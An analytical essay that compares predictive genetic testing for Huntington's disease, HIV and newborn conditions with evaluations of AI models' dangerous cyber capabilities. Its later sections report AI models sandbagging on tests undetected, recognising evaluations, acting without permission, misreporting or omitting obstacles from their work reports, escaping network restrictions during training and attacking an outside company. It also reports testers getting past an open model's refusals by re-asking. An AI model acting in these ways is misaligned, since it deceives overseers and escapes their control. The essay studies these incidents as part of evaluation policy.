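False optimism doesn't explain why these people avoid testing, so something else must. Perhaps the dread after a bad result is stronger than the relief after a good one. The economist Botond Kőszegi proposed such a model in 2003. Oster and colleagues rejected it in their original paper, partly because it could not produce biased beliefs. That argument now applies only to people with clear signs of the disease, who are a minority of those deciding whether to test.

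Even their optimism may be a symptom of the disease rather than a way of protecting their feelings. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that Huntington's damages brain regions that help people recognise their own impairments. In a study they cite, which followed known carriers until visible symptoms appeared, half of those who developed symptoms did not notice them. These carriers had already taken the test, yet they still held false beliefs about their health. For such people, the model overstates what a test takes away, and it may also overstate how well they will plan afterwards.

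Interviews suggest that hope can survive without optimism. In *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, a woman named Aileen describes herself as 70% or 80% convinced that she has the gene variant. She declines the test because "not knowing for sure allows me to have hope". Her estimate is higher than the usual odds for the child of an affected parent, but she values the remaining 20% or 30% chance that she doesn't have the variant. A model in which untested people comfortably believe they are healthy doesn't explain her choice. It also doesn't explain why 70.5% of UK test-takers wanted to reduce uncertainty, since people with that belief would have no uncertainty to reduce.

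### How people feel after a result

If dread is the main harm of testing, people who receive bad news should show it. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 participants in the Canadian testing programme for a year. Laboratories could not yet measure the gene directly, so participants learned only whether their risk had changed. It had gone up for 37, gone down for 58 and stayed the same for 40.

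The people with increased risk were no more distressed or depressed at any follow-up than before the test, and their scores improved slightly over the year. After twelve months, both they and the people with decreased risk were less depressed and had higher well-being than the group whose risk had not changed, which suggests that even bad news was better than continued uncertainty.

The comparison group makes that conclusion less secure. *Adverse psychological events occurring in the first year after predictive testing* (Lawson, Wiggins et al., 1996) divides the same programme's participants more finely. Of the 40 people without a new risk estimate, 17 had received an uninformative result and 23 had not been tested. The 17 had prepared for an answer and been disappointed, which could have lowered their well-being. The 23 may have differed from the other participants from the beginning. All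 the participants also received counselling before and after the test, so the study provides little evidence about people who get a result without it.

Before testing programmes for Huntington's disease began, many people feared that bad results would lead to suicides. Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide*, surveyed testing centres around the world about 4,527 people who had taken the test. They found 5 suicides, 21 suicide attempts and 18 psychiatric hospitalisations, which together affected 0.97% of the group. All five people who died already had signs of the disease, which itself often causes depression.

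The result does seem to have mattered for some people. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had one of these events in the first year, 11 had received an increased-risk result. If results had made no difference, the proportion would probably have been nearer to half. Recent psychiatric illness and unemployment were also associated with a higher risk of these events, which gives counsellors some idea of who needs most support. The study shows that such events are uncommon after testing, but it can't show how many of them testing caused because it had no comparable group of untested people. Centres also may not have heard about every event.

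A randomised trial can separate the effect of a result from the differences between people who do and don't want one. No such trial exists for Huntington's disease, but the REVEAL study was one for Alzheimer's. Researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and tested them for ε4, a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. They then told a randomly chosen group their results and withheld the results from the others. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. HealthDay's *Apolipoprotein E Genotype Disclosure May Not Be Harmful* reports that, among those who were told, test-related distress was lower in people who learned they did not have ε4.

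REVEAL supports the view that people can cope with unwelcome genetic news when no treatment exists. It is only partial evidence about Huntington's, because people with the ε4 version have a good chance of never developing Alzheimer's, while most Huntington's carriers will almost certainly develop the disease. REVEAL's participants had also agreed in advance to learn their results.

Even a good result can be hard to live with. *Psychological reactions to predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (2020), based on interviews with 33 people who were or had been at risk, reports that coping was difficult whichever result they received. Many had expected the disease for years before they were tested. Those who tested negative wanted more follow-up appointments than they got.

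### Whether low uptake counts against the test

More than 80% of people at risk in the UK have turned the test down. A critic could argue that more of them would want the test if planning were worth much.

Some of the 80% have made no judgment about the test, however. Baig and colleagues note that many people at risk may not know that a relative has the disease, and that others may be put off by travel, missed work or an inflexible testing process. But the PHAROS participants all knew their risk, few of them complained about cost or time, and they also tested at a low rate, so most people who know their risk evidently think they are better off not knowing the result.

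That is strong evidence against telling everyone to test, but weak evidence against offering the test. Of the two women in the table, one gains 0.03 from testing and the other loses 0.02, so testing both produces a total gain of 0.01. If each can decide for herself, only the first takes the test, and the total gain is 0.03. In a population with many more women like the second, uptake would be very low and compulsory testing would make people worse off on average, but the test would be worth just as much to the women who chose it.

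There is some reason to doubt this defence's assumption that people can judge how they would react. In surveys taken before the test existed, far more people expressed interest than later took it, so people mispredicted at least their own decisions. Those who decline might also be wrong about how they would feel, since the Canadian participants who received bad news were doing well after a year. But those participants had volunteered, perhaps because they knew they could cope. Settling the matter would require an experiment that gave results to people who did not want them, which no ethics committee would allow.

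People at risk of an untreatable disease know more about themselves than anyone else does. Anderson, who led the study of people who declined testing, argues in Georgetown University Medical Center's account of it that clinicians should support people who never want the test as well as those who do. She also thinks that people who decline would benefit from counselling, which clinics usually offer only to those who come forward for testing. Oster and colleagues conclude from their model that if a woman is right to avoid the test, learning her result by accident, say from a medical record or a careless relative, makes her worse off, even though the result is true and might help her plan.

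## Test results that protect or inform other people

A woman who declines the Huntington's test because it would do her no good may be right about herself but overlook the effect on other people. Suppose she has no effective response to the result, and testing would leave her 5 points worse off overall because dread outweighs the gains from planning. If other people could use the result to avoid losses of 20 points, testing her would produce a net gain of 15 points, yet she would have no selfish reason to agree to it.

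The FDA licensed the first test for antibodies to HIV on 2 March 1985, two years before it approved the first drug to treat it. In those two years, someone who tested positive could not get treatment but could infect other people through blood, sex, shared needles or pregnancy.

### Donated blood

The FDA licensed the HTLV-III antibody test for screening donated blood and plasma, where an effective response did exist because blood banks could discard donations that tested positive. By July 1986, virtually every blood-collecting facility in the United States was using the test, according to *Impact of Routine HTLV-III Antibody Testing on Public Health* (1986).

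Blood banks could also tolerate some false positives. The US Centers for Disease Control report *Human T-Lymphotropic Virus Type III/ Lymphadenopathy-Associated Virus Antibody Testing at Alternate Sites* cites a specificity of 99.8% among donors in one large city, which means the test wrongly flags about 2 in every 1,000 uninfected donations. Losing two good units of blood is worth it to keep out an infected one. But if, say, one donor in 1,000 were infected, about two thirds of the positive results would be false, and each false result could leave a healthy person fearing AIDS.

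The test also created a new danger to the blood supply. Before the test was licensed, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported concerns that gay men who had stopped giving blood would start again to find out whether they were infected. Antibodies take time to form, so the test could miss a recent infection and let infected blood through. The federal government therefore paid for free testing away from blood banks. By the end of 1985 there were 874 of these sites, and 79,100 people had used them. The sites protected patients who needed blood, whatever visitors did with their results, because people could get tested without donating.

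### Testing individuals

At the separate sites, 17.3% of people tested positive repeatedly. If the test's specificity was the same as among donors, at most 2 of the 173 positives in every 1,000 people were false. Unlike screening donated blood, testing these people could protect anyone only by changing what people did. *Implementing Routine HIV Testing* reports that health officials hoped people who tested negative would take more care to stay uninfected and people who tested positive would take steps to avoid infecting others.

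The people tested ran serious risks. Those with AIDS faced discrimination in housing, employment, insurance and medical care, and some commentators wanted to quarantine them. Even taking the test could suggest that someone was gay or injected drugs, according to Time magazine. Many activists urged gay men not to take it, but also asked for test sites away from blood banks for those who wanted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Currently Required of Blood Donors* reports that many gay groups and health workers opposed the test because they thought it inconclusive and feared that the results would not stay confidential.

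Doubts about what a result meant were reasonable at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Region* (1985), Shirley Fannin, a Los Angeles County health official, explained that the test showed exposure to the virus but not whether the virus was still present, and said the test was not really useful to people at high risk. Within about a year, the CDC was treating a positive result as a sign that someone was infected and could probably infect others.

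*Evidence and the Politics of Deimplementation* (Johns, Bayer and Fairchild, 2016) describes a 1985 compromise in which officials and activists agreed that counselling should always come before and after an HIV test, so that people took it voluntarily and understood the result. Official recommendations also called for specific consent, preferably in writing, which doctors did not usually seek for a blood test. These rules make sense if the person tested bears most of the risk and other people get much of the benefit. From the mid-1990s, the person tested had more to gain, because a positive result could lead to treatment with drugs that prolonged life. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, CDC dropped the requirements for written consent and pre-test counselling in 2006, despite resistance from some physicians and advocates.

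### An experiment in Malawi

People who choose to learn their HIV status may already be more careful than others, which makes it hard to measure whether the result changes their behaviour. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) addressed this problem with an experiment in rural Malawi.

In 2004, nurses went door to door offering free HIV tests, and 91% of people accepted. The results took two to four months, so each person drew a token from a bag for a voucher worth between nothing and three dollars, which they could cash when they collected their result. The vouchers averaged about a day's wage. The researchers also randomly chose where to put the tents in which people collected results. Because chance affected who learned their status, Thornton could separate the effect of knowing it from the effect of being a careful person.

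Most people with HIV had no effective response available to them. Drugs that slow HIV existed by then, but few people in poor countries could get them. Even where clinics had the drugs, most patients had to wait for treatment until they had severe symptoms. Only 34% of participants expected treatment to reach most people in their area within five years. Nurses referred people with HIV to the nearest permanent clinic for more counselling but did not treat the virus.

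Without a voucher, 34% of people collected their results. A voucher of any value raised this by 43 percentage points, and even one worth a tenth of a day's wage made a large difference. Thornton concluded that if fear and stigma kept people from learning their status at all, as many had assumed, small payments could easily overcome these barriers.

Getting people to act on the result was harder. About two months later, interviewers who did not know anyone's status visited participants in two of the three districts. They gave each person about 30 cents and offered to sell them condoms at half the subsidised price. The table shows the estimated effects of learning the result among people who had been sexually active before the test.

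| Effect of learning the result | HIV-positive (52 people) | HIV-negative (956 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought any condoms | +18 points | −7 points |
| Condoms bought per person | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Share who had sex in those two months | −8 points | 0 points |

Thornton reports larger effects for people with HIV, of 25 points and 1.7 condoms, but these are the gaps between the two columns. With only 52 people, even the extra 1.4 condoms falls just short of conventional statistical significance. A different model, fitted to those 52 alone, gave a clearer effect of 37 points on the share who bought any condoms, but Thornton prefers the simpler model. The half-hour of counselling that came with the result may also explain some of the effect.

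Even if the effect is real, it is small. Participants who reported having sex did so about five times a month on average, so two extra condoms would last less than two weeks. They would prevent an infection only if the buyer used them with a partner who did not already have the virus. Condom purchases from ordinary shops also did not clearly increase.

Disbelief may explain part of this. At the follow-up, about half of those who had collected a positive result still said there was no chance that they were infected. Perhaps they did not believe the nurses, or did not want to tell an interviewer. People who had collected a negative result did believe it. Only about one in eight still thought they might be infected, compared with half of the HIV-negative people who had not collected their results. However, those who had collected a negative result bought no more condoms than those who had not.

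People who test positive for HIV also no longer need condoms to avoid catching it, so their remaining reason to use them is concern for their partner. A negative result could make people more careful or make them feel safe. Thornton cites a study of people in San Francisco by Boozer and Philipson (2000), in which behaviour depended on whether the result surprised them. People who had thought they were at risk and tested negative increased their sexual contact by 20%, while people who had thought they were safe and tested positive cut theirs by half. Thornton looked for a similar pattern in Malawi and did not find one.

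Later evidence is no more encouraging. *A Lost Opportunity to Reduce Future Risk Among Justice-Involved Young Adults* found that unprotected sex increased more among people in the year after their first HIV test than among people who had never been tested. The comparison was not randomised, and people may seek a test because their sex lives are changing.

Door-to-door testing was also expensive, at about $50 per person including counselling. Where one person in ten has HIV, a programme would spend about $500 to inform one infected person, before preventing any infections. Thornton compares this with a trial in Tanzania that treated other sexually transmitted diseases and prevented HIV infections for about $218 each. She concludes that governments should explore other kinds of prevention first, although testing might be worthwhile in high-risk groups.

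### Who can use the result, and who bears the cost

Blood banks and Malawian villagers could both learn who had HIV, but only the blood banks could reliably use that knowledge to protect other people. Three differences between the two cases seem to matter, and they apply to other tests too.

A blood bank receives every result directly. In Malawi, however, nurses gave each person their result privately, even when both members of a couple were tested. An uninfected wife would learn of her husband's infection only if he told her, although she had the most reason to use the result.

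The blood bank also had the means to act, and needed nobody else's cooperation. A couple has to agree to use condoms every time. (A regulator who receives an AI developer's evaluation results may be closer to one position or the other, depending on its powers.)

Finally, protecting others places a burden on someone. When a donor tests positive, the blood bank loses a unit of blood and the donor has to live with the news. A villager with HIV had to live with the news and also buy the condoms, out of concern for somebody else. Thornton's vouchers paid people to learn their status, which worked well, but did not pay them to act on it. In the opening example, a payment of 6 would persuade the woman to take the test and still leave the others 14 better off, but the payment would be wasted if nobody used her result.

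Inherited diseases raise the same problems within families. *Impact of diagnostic genetic testing for familial dementia* (van der Schaar, Visser and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic, most of whom already had dementia. Finding a genetic cause could not cure them, but it could inform their children about their own risk. The six patients with a positive result talked about the testing less over time, which may mean that some relatives heard little about it. In interviews, people with negative results were relieved for their children, while people with positive results were distressed about their children but valued the clarity. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are.

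Relatives can also learn things they never asked to know. If a man whose maternal grandfather had Huntington's disease tests positive, his mother almost certainly carries the mutation too. She may have chosen not to take the test, and keeping his result from her may be difficult.

### Screening newborns

In most countries with newborn screening, a nurse or midwife takes a few drops of blood from a baby's heel and a laboratory tests them for a list of diseases. The best-known criteria for choosing these diseases come from Wilson and Jungner's 1968 report for the World Health Organization. One of the ten is that there should be an accepted treatment for patients with recognised disease. Screening programmes approach healthy people who have not asked for help, so it seems fair to expect the programmes to have something to offer.

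Applied strictly, this criterion counts only benefits to the baby. Those who would relax it point out that a result at birth could spare a family years of searching for the cause of a child's symptoms. Parents could also arrange support earlier and decide whether to have another child before the disease appeared in the first. Researchers could study the disease from the start of life.

Parents value learning about their child's condition and having information for reproductive choices. *Utility of Genetic Testing from the Perspective of Parents/Caregivers* (Hayeems, Luca and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of parents and other caregivers who had received genetic results, usually about a child. Knowledge of the condition was a theme in about 70% of the studies and reproductive choice in about 61%. But many of the children already had developmental problems and their parents had been looking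 for an answer, unlike the parents of an apparently healthy newborn. Hayeems and colleagues also acknowledge that parents cannot give an authentic account of the child's own view.

The main difficulty with screening a baby for the parents' sake is that the baby cannot consent, and will grow up with a label that may affect how parents, schools and doctors treat them well before any symptoms appear. Parents might become anxious about every stumble and lose years of simply enjoying a healthy-looking child.

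### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy causes progressive muscle weakness, mostly in boys, who eventually need a wheelchair and die early. A mother who carries a variant that causes the disease has a 50% chance of passing it on to each son, so diagnosing a child early can matter a great deal to parents planning another.

The United States keeps a national list of diseases it recommends that states screen for, and one criterion for inclusion is that effective treatment is available. On 16 December 2025, the health secretary added Duchenne muscular dystrophy to the list. The Health Resources and Services Administration's *Addition of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025) cites approved treatments that are not cures but help children walk for longer and extend heart and lung function. The expert committee that normally advised on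 additions ceased to exist after its evidence review but before it could make a recommendation, so the agency asked for public comments and then made one itself.

Of 379 responses, 366 supported the addition and 11 opposed it. Besides earlier treatment, supporters mentioned support services and a shorter search for a diagnosis. Families with several affected children also mentioned being better prepared for the later ones. People chose whether to respond, and Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Historic Victory* (2025) describes more than a decade of campaigning by that patient group, so the 97% majority does not measure public opinion.

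The opponents made a serious point when they noted the lack of data showing that it helps to start treatment in the newborn period. A treatment can satisfy Wilson and Jungner's criterion without giving a reason to test early, as with the drugs for Huntington's symptoms. The agency replied that early identification would allow doctors to monitor a child and begin treatment before substantial physical decline. That is plausible, but the agency also accepted that further studies were needed to establish the best time to start. Until those studies are done, much of the certain benefit of a result at birth is to the parents.

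Opponents also objected to false positives and to the cost. The agency thought laboratories could reduce false positives with further tests on the same blood spot. Many insurers will have to cover the screening without charging families, but state laboratories still need money for equipment and staff. The federal list does not oblige states to screen, so at the start of 2026 most American babies were not tested for Duchenne, even though the test was recommended. Muscular Dystrophy News' *Advocates cheer federal push to test every newborn for Duchenne* reported at the time of the decision that only Ohio and Minnesota were screening. Arizona, Massachusetts and New York had passed laws to begin, and about a dozen other states were considering it.

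### Why clinics don't test children for Huntington's disease

International guidelines recommend against predictive testing for Huntington's disease before the age of 18, although a laboratory could check a few drops of a child's blood for the genetic expansion that causes it, and some parents would want to know the result.

The main reason to handle the two diseases differently is the age at which they begin. Duchenne appears in childhood, so screening gives the family the diagnosis only a few years earlier than they would otherwise get it, and the parents will have to make the decisions either way. A Huntington's test at birth would bring the news forward by more than 40 years and take away a choice that the child could later make as an adult. Most adults at risk decline the test, so testing every child at risk would force a result on many people who would have refused it. The child loses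 little by waiting until 18, because there is no treatment to miss.

Quarrell, Clarke and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Testing of Minors for Huntington's Disease*, looked at how often clinics make exceptions. They found 60 tests of minors in the UK between 1994 and 2015 (0.63% of all predictive tests) and 23 in the Netherlands between 1997 and 2016. About four in five of these minors were 16 or 17, and the most common reason for testing was that they were nearly 18 and had already had counselling.

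In several of the other exceptions, waiting would not have preserved the young person's choice, or somebody else had a stake in the result. Some of the young people were expecting a child and had to decide about prenatal testing within weeks. Two would never be able to consent because of conditions such as severe autism, and their carers needed to plan. Others were in foster or institutional care and would probably get less support after 18.

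A more troubling exception involved siblings who all wanted to be tested together. Clinicians repeatedly tried to leave out the younger ones, but this made them feel isolated from the family, and the clinicians eventually tested them after careful counselling. Quarrell and colleagues call this controversial and do not want it to set a precedent. A teenager who asks for a test because everyone else in the family is having one may be choosing freely or giving in to pressure, and a counsellor will often struggle to tell which.

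There is little evidence for the age limit. Quarrell and colleagues describe it as based on theoretical concerns, expert opinion and long-standing practice, and they did not know how the young people in their study fared in the long term. They recommend keeping the limit and following up those who are tested as exceptions. Most of the teenagers in the study had asked for the test themselves, so even if they coped well, their experience would be little guide to how younger children would cope if it was their parents who wanted the answer.

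## How AI evaluations differ from a Huntington's test

The most important difference between a company testing a model and a woman deciding whether to take the Huntington's test is that the company decides what happens to its model. This strengthens the case for evaluating without a safeguard, though some of the other differences weaken it.

### Accuracy

The Huntington's test gives most people a firm answer, whether positive or negative. The main exception is a result in the uncertain range of 36 to 39 repeats. In *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, 25 of the 248 tested relatives who carried the expansion were in that range.

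Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot rule out a higher one, because a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. On one benchmark of memory flaws in software, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

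Suppose half of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluation catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. It flags 30 models and clears 70, of which 20 are dangerous. A cleared model therefore still has a 29% chance of being dangerous. (Real evaluators are worse off, because they don't know what share they catch.)

Since 2024, successes have become more convincing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a misconfigured router gave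 the models an easier start than AISI intended. The result proves that the models can break into the simulated network, but leaves some doubt about whether they could break into a real one.

A model's failures on tests, on the other hand, have become harder to trust. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, when told to try, without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that models hide abilities unprompted, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's own tests found little progress in its biological capabilities since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model held back, although the firms may have tested different things.

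A developer therefore can't get the equivalent of a negative Huntington's result. That matters less here because the dispute is about a developer that has found a dangerous capability, and evaluations can establish that a model has one.

### Who bears the risk

Someone who learns that she carries the Huntington's gene plans for her own illness, but when a company learns that its model can break into well-defended networks, most of the people in danger work outside the company.

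Suppose releasing a model earns its developer 100, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes 300 of harm. Withholding it is worth 0. Without a test, releasing the model is better, because it is worth 40 on average (100 minus 20% of 300). With a perfect test, the developer could release the model only if it were safe, which is worth 80 on average (80% of 100), so the test is worth 40.

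Now suppose the developer bears only 30 of the harm. Releasing a dangerous model still leaves it 70 better off, so it releases the model whatever the test shows, and the test is worth 0 to it. Testing is more valuable to the public than to the developer, and a developer left to itself may not act on what it finds.

People outside the company can make plans if they hear the result. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian, lists some of its advice: disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, retiring obsolete ones and rehearsing for attacks. None of these steps requires control over the model. But AISI published the result on 1 December 2026, two weeks after GPT-6.2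 Astra went on sale and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra did. A Huntington's carrier gets her result before anyone else, but the people who most needed to plan for this one were among the last to know.

### Whether a developer may decline to know

A woman at risk of Huntington's disease may refuse the test, and few people would criticise her. The knowledge could hurt her, she did nothing to cause the risk, and her not knowing usually leaves other people no worse off, though this is less clear for her children and partner.

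It is hard to see how a developer could justify not testing in the same way. It does not dread the result, it built the model, and its ignorance exposes other people to harm. Declining to test also can't keep the capability unknown, since anyone with access to the model can run their own tests.

A developer may still have a motive not to test. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules call for the company to halt further development when a model reaches the higher of two cyber thresholds, and to resume only once it has specified good enough safeguards. A company with rules like these can lose money by testing, much as the woman in the earlier example lost money when her insurer demanded her result. But the halt exists to protect other people from the model, and a company has no obvious right to avoid it by not testing.

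A better reason for refusing to test is that the test itself may be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that can't contain such an evaluation should probably not run it yet. That risk is a reason to improve containment, but it doesn't justify releasing the model untested.

Many people decline the Huntington's test because they could never unlearn the result. A company has no comparable reason to fear knowing what an AI evaluation finds, which strengthens the case for running one.

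### Withholding the model

Nobody can remove the extra CAG repeats from the cells of someone who carries the Huntington's mutation, but an AI developer can withhold a model, delay its release, or restrict some of its functions. Any of these is an effective response if it makes harm from the model less likely. So a developer said to have "no effective response" usually just has none that would let it sell the product as planned.

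OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the capability, which is sensible when a test can't rule a capability out.

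In later tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model. Its advanced cyber functions were restricted for ordinary users and initially available only to a small group of testers.

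OpenAI says it did not yet have adequate safeguards when it first raised the alarm. It used the delay to build some. In its tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop a task midway. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that nothing useful changes when a test finds a danger and no safeguard is ready.

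It is less clear how much of the change came from the evaluation. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack, after which it paused some training for two weeks, and it might have strengthened its safeguards without the evaluation. OpenAI, not an outside party, judged the new safeguards sufficient under its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that framework at the time.

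Restricting a model also has drawbacks, some of which fall on users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened the restrictions with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, yet is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. Some of the people who use it for that work defend networks for a living, so tighter restrictions can also reduce safety.

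GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of withholding. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Because these faults arose during ordinary work, OpenAI could not address them by restricting access to one set of functions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

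OpenAI gave up a product because of a test result, which the objection to testing implies companies won't do. But the sacrifice was modest, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched less than two months later. The same decision would be much harder for a company with only one model to sell.

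The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, also raises doubt about OpenAI's standard for releasing models. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway and said it was investigating. The new fault may have been milder, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether the model improved or the standard slipped.

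### When withholding fails

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can never withdraw the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An evaluation can prevent this loss of control only if it happens before publication. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

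Withholding achieves less if a rival has the same capability or soon will. AISI found that the open models it tested in 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern continues, a developer that keeps a dangerous capability private delays its spread by several months at most, and by less if a closed rival releases one sooner. The delay is still worth something to people who use it to repair their systems. (AISI cautions that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.)

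A model can also do harm before anyone releases it. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. Deciding not to sell the model would have made no difference. OpenAI had to stop the run, and then suspended most work with its most capable models. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

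For dangers of this kind, the useful evaluations are those run before a model is used internally. OpenAI introduced one for Astra that can block the company's own staff from using a model. Barnett and Thiergart warn that even this may be too late, because a sufficiently capable and badly motivated model could escape control during training, before the finished model is evaluated.

### How long a result lasts

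A Huntington's result stays true for life. A woman who is tested at 25 can still rely on it at 45, and she may have twenty healthy years to use it.

An AI evaluation that finds a capability stays accurate much longer than one that doesn't. A model that has broken into a practice network will still be able to do so next year, and its successors probably will too. But a model that failed may succeed once someone gives it better tools or a larger budget, and a company may release a stronger model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its leading model within eleven weeks. UNIAN reports that AISI's team spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for at least a few months, but the models solved it at the first attempt.

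Forecasts based on evaluations have also gone out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. That revision raises the expected growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. An organisation that planned its defences around the November figure would have started too late.

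These results soon go out of date, which weakens the case for testing when its only benefit is to inform plans that take a long time to carry out. A hospital may need years to replace its old computer systems, and the capability could spread long before it finishes. Developers also have to keep repeating their tests and paying for them, while a person needs only one blood test for Huntington's.

But safeguards can also arrive quickly. OpenAI first warned about Astra and declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days later. Even if that judgment was too generous, a developer that finds a danger today has good reason to hold the model back and work on safeguards. People with Huntington's have waited much longer. As *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* recounts, scientists isolated the gene in 1993, which made direct testing possible, and regulators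 have still not approved a drug that slows the disease.

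## Using test results to find a remedy

Many people in Huntington's families have spent part of that wait visiting researchers who had no treatment to offer them. The researchers needed to see them because it is hard to develop a drug for a slow brain disease without first observing how it progresses untreated.

Researchers begin by finding people who have the disease or will get it, and examine them every year to learn how quickly they decline. The yearly records show which measurements change steadily enough for a trial to rely on. Later, the same people can serve as a comparison group for a new drug, or volunteer to take it. Several of these stages require detecting the disease or the gene, so a test that offers nothing to the person tested at the time can still help produce an effective response for other people, or for that person twenty years later.

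That would answer the objection to testing, at least in the long run, but it would not by itself justify the predictive test, because the research might not require telling healthy people their results.

### Measuring the gene without telling the person

PHAROS, the source of the findings on retirement and divorce, began as a study of whether experienced clinicians can recognise the onset of Huntington's disease. According to Georgetown University Medical Center, its participants had not taken the predictive test, and they let the researchers analyse their genes on the understanding that nobody would tell them the results.

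The clinicians who examined them were not told the results either, because a clinician who knows that a man carries the expansion may mistake an ordinary fidget for the beginning of chorea. They still made mistakes. *Phenotype–genotype discrepancies in the prospective Huntington at‐risk observational study* (Shoulson, Eberly and colleagues, 2019) looked at cases in which investigators judged that the disease had begun in someone with fewer than 37 repeats. The clinicians could not have found these errors without the gene results, even by examining the same people again.

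Such errors can hide a drug's effect. Suppose a drug halves the number of cases in a trial, from 20 among 100 untreated carriers to 10 among 100 treated carriers. If clinicians also wrongly diagnose 5 healthy people in each group, they will count 25 cases against 15, and the drug will seem to prevent only 40% of cases. *Clinical-Genetic Associations in the Prospective Huntington at Risk Observational Study (PHAROS)* (2016) then used the same participants to look for the earliest features that distinguish carriers, so that later trials could measure them.

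Enroll-HD, the registry that supplied the comparison patients for AMT-130, works in the same way on a much larger scale. It had almost 25,000 participants at 159 clinics in 21 countries when Sathe, Ware and colleagues described it in *Enroll-HD* (2021). At a yearly visit lasting between 45 minutes and two and a half hours, staff assess each participant's movement, thinking, behaviour and everyday functioning. A central laboratory in Italy counts everyone's CAG repeats but doesn't give the count to the participant or the clinic. Relatives who don't want to know their status can join as "genotype unknown". Staff identify these relatives as carriers or non-carriers only in the data they release to researchers, where each relative has a different code from their registry code.

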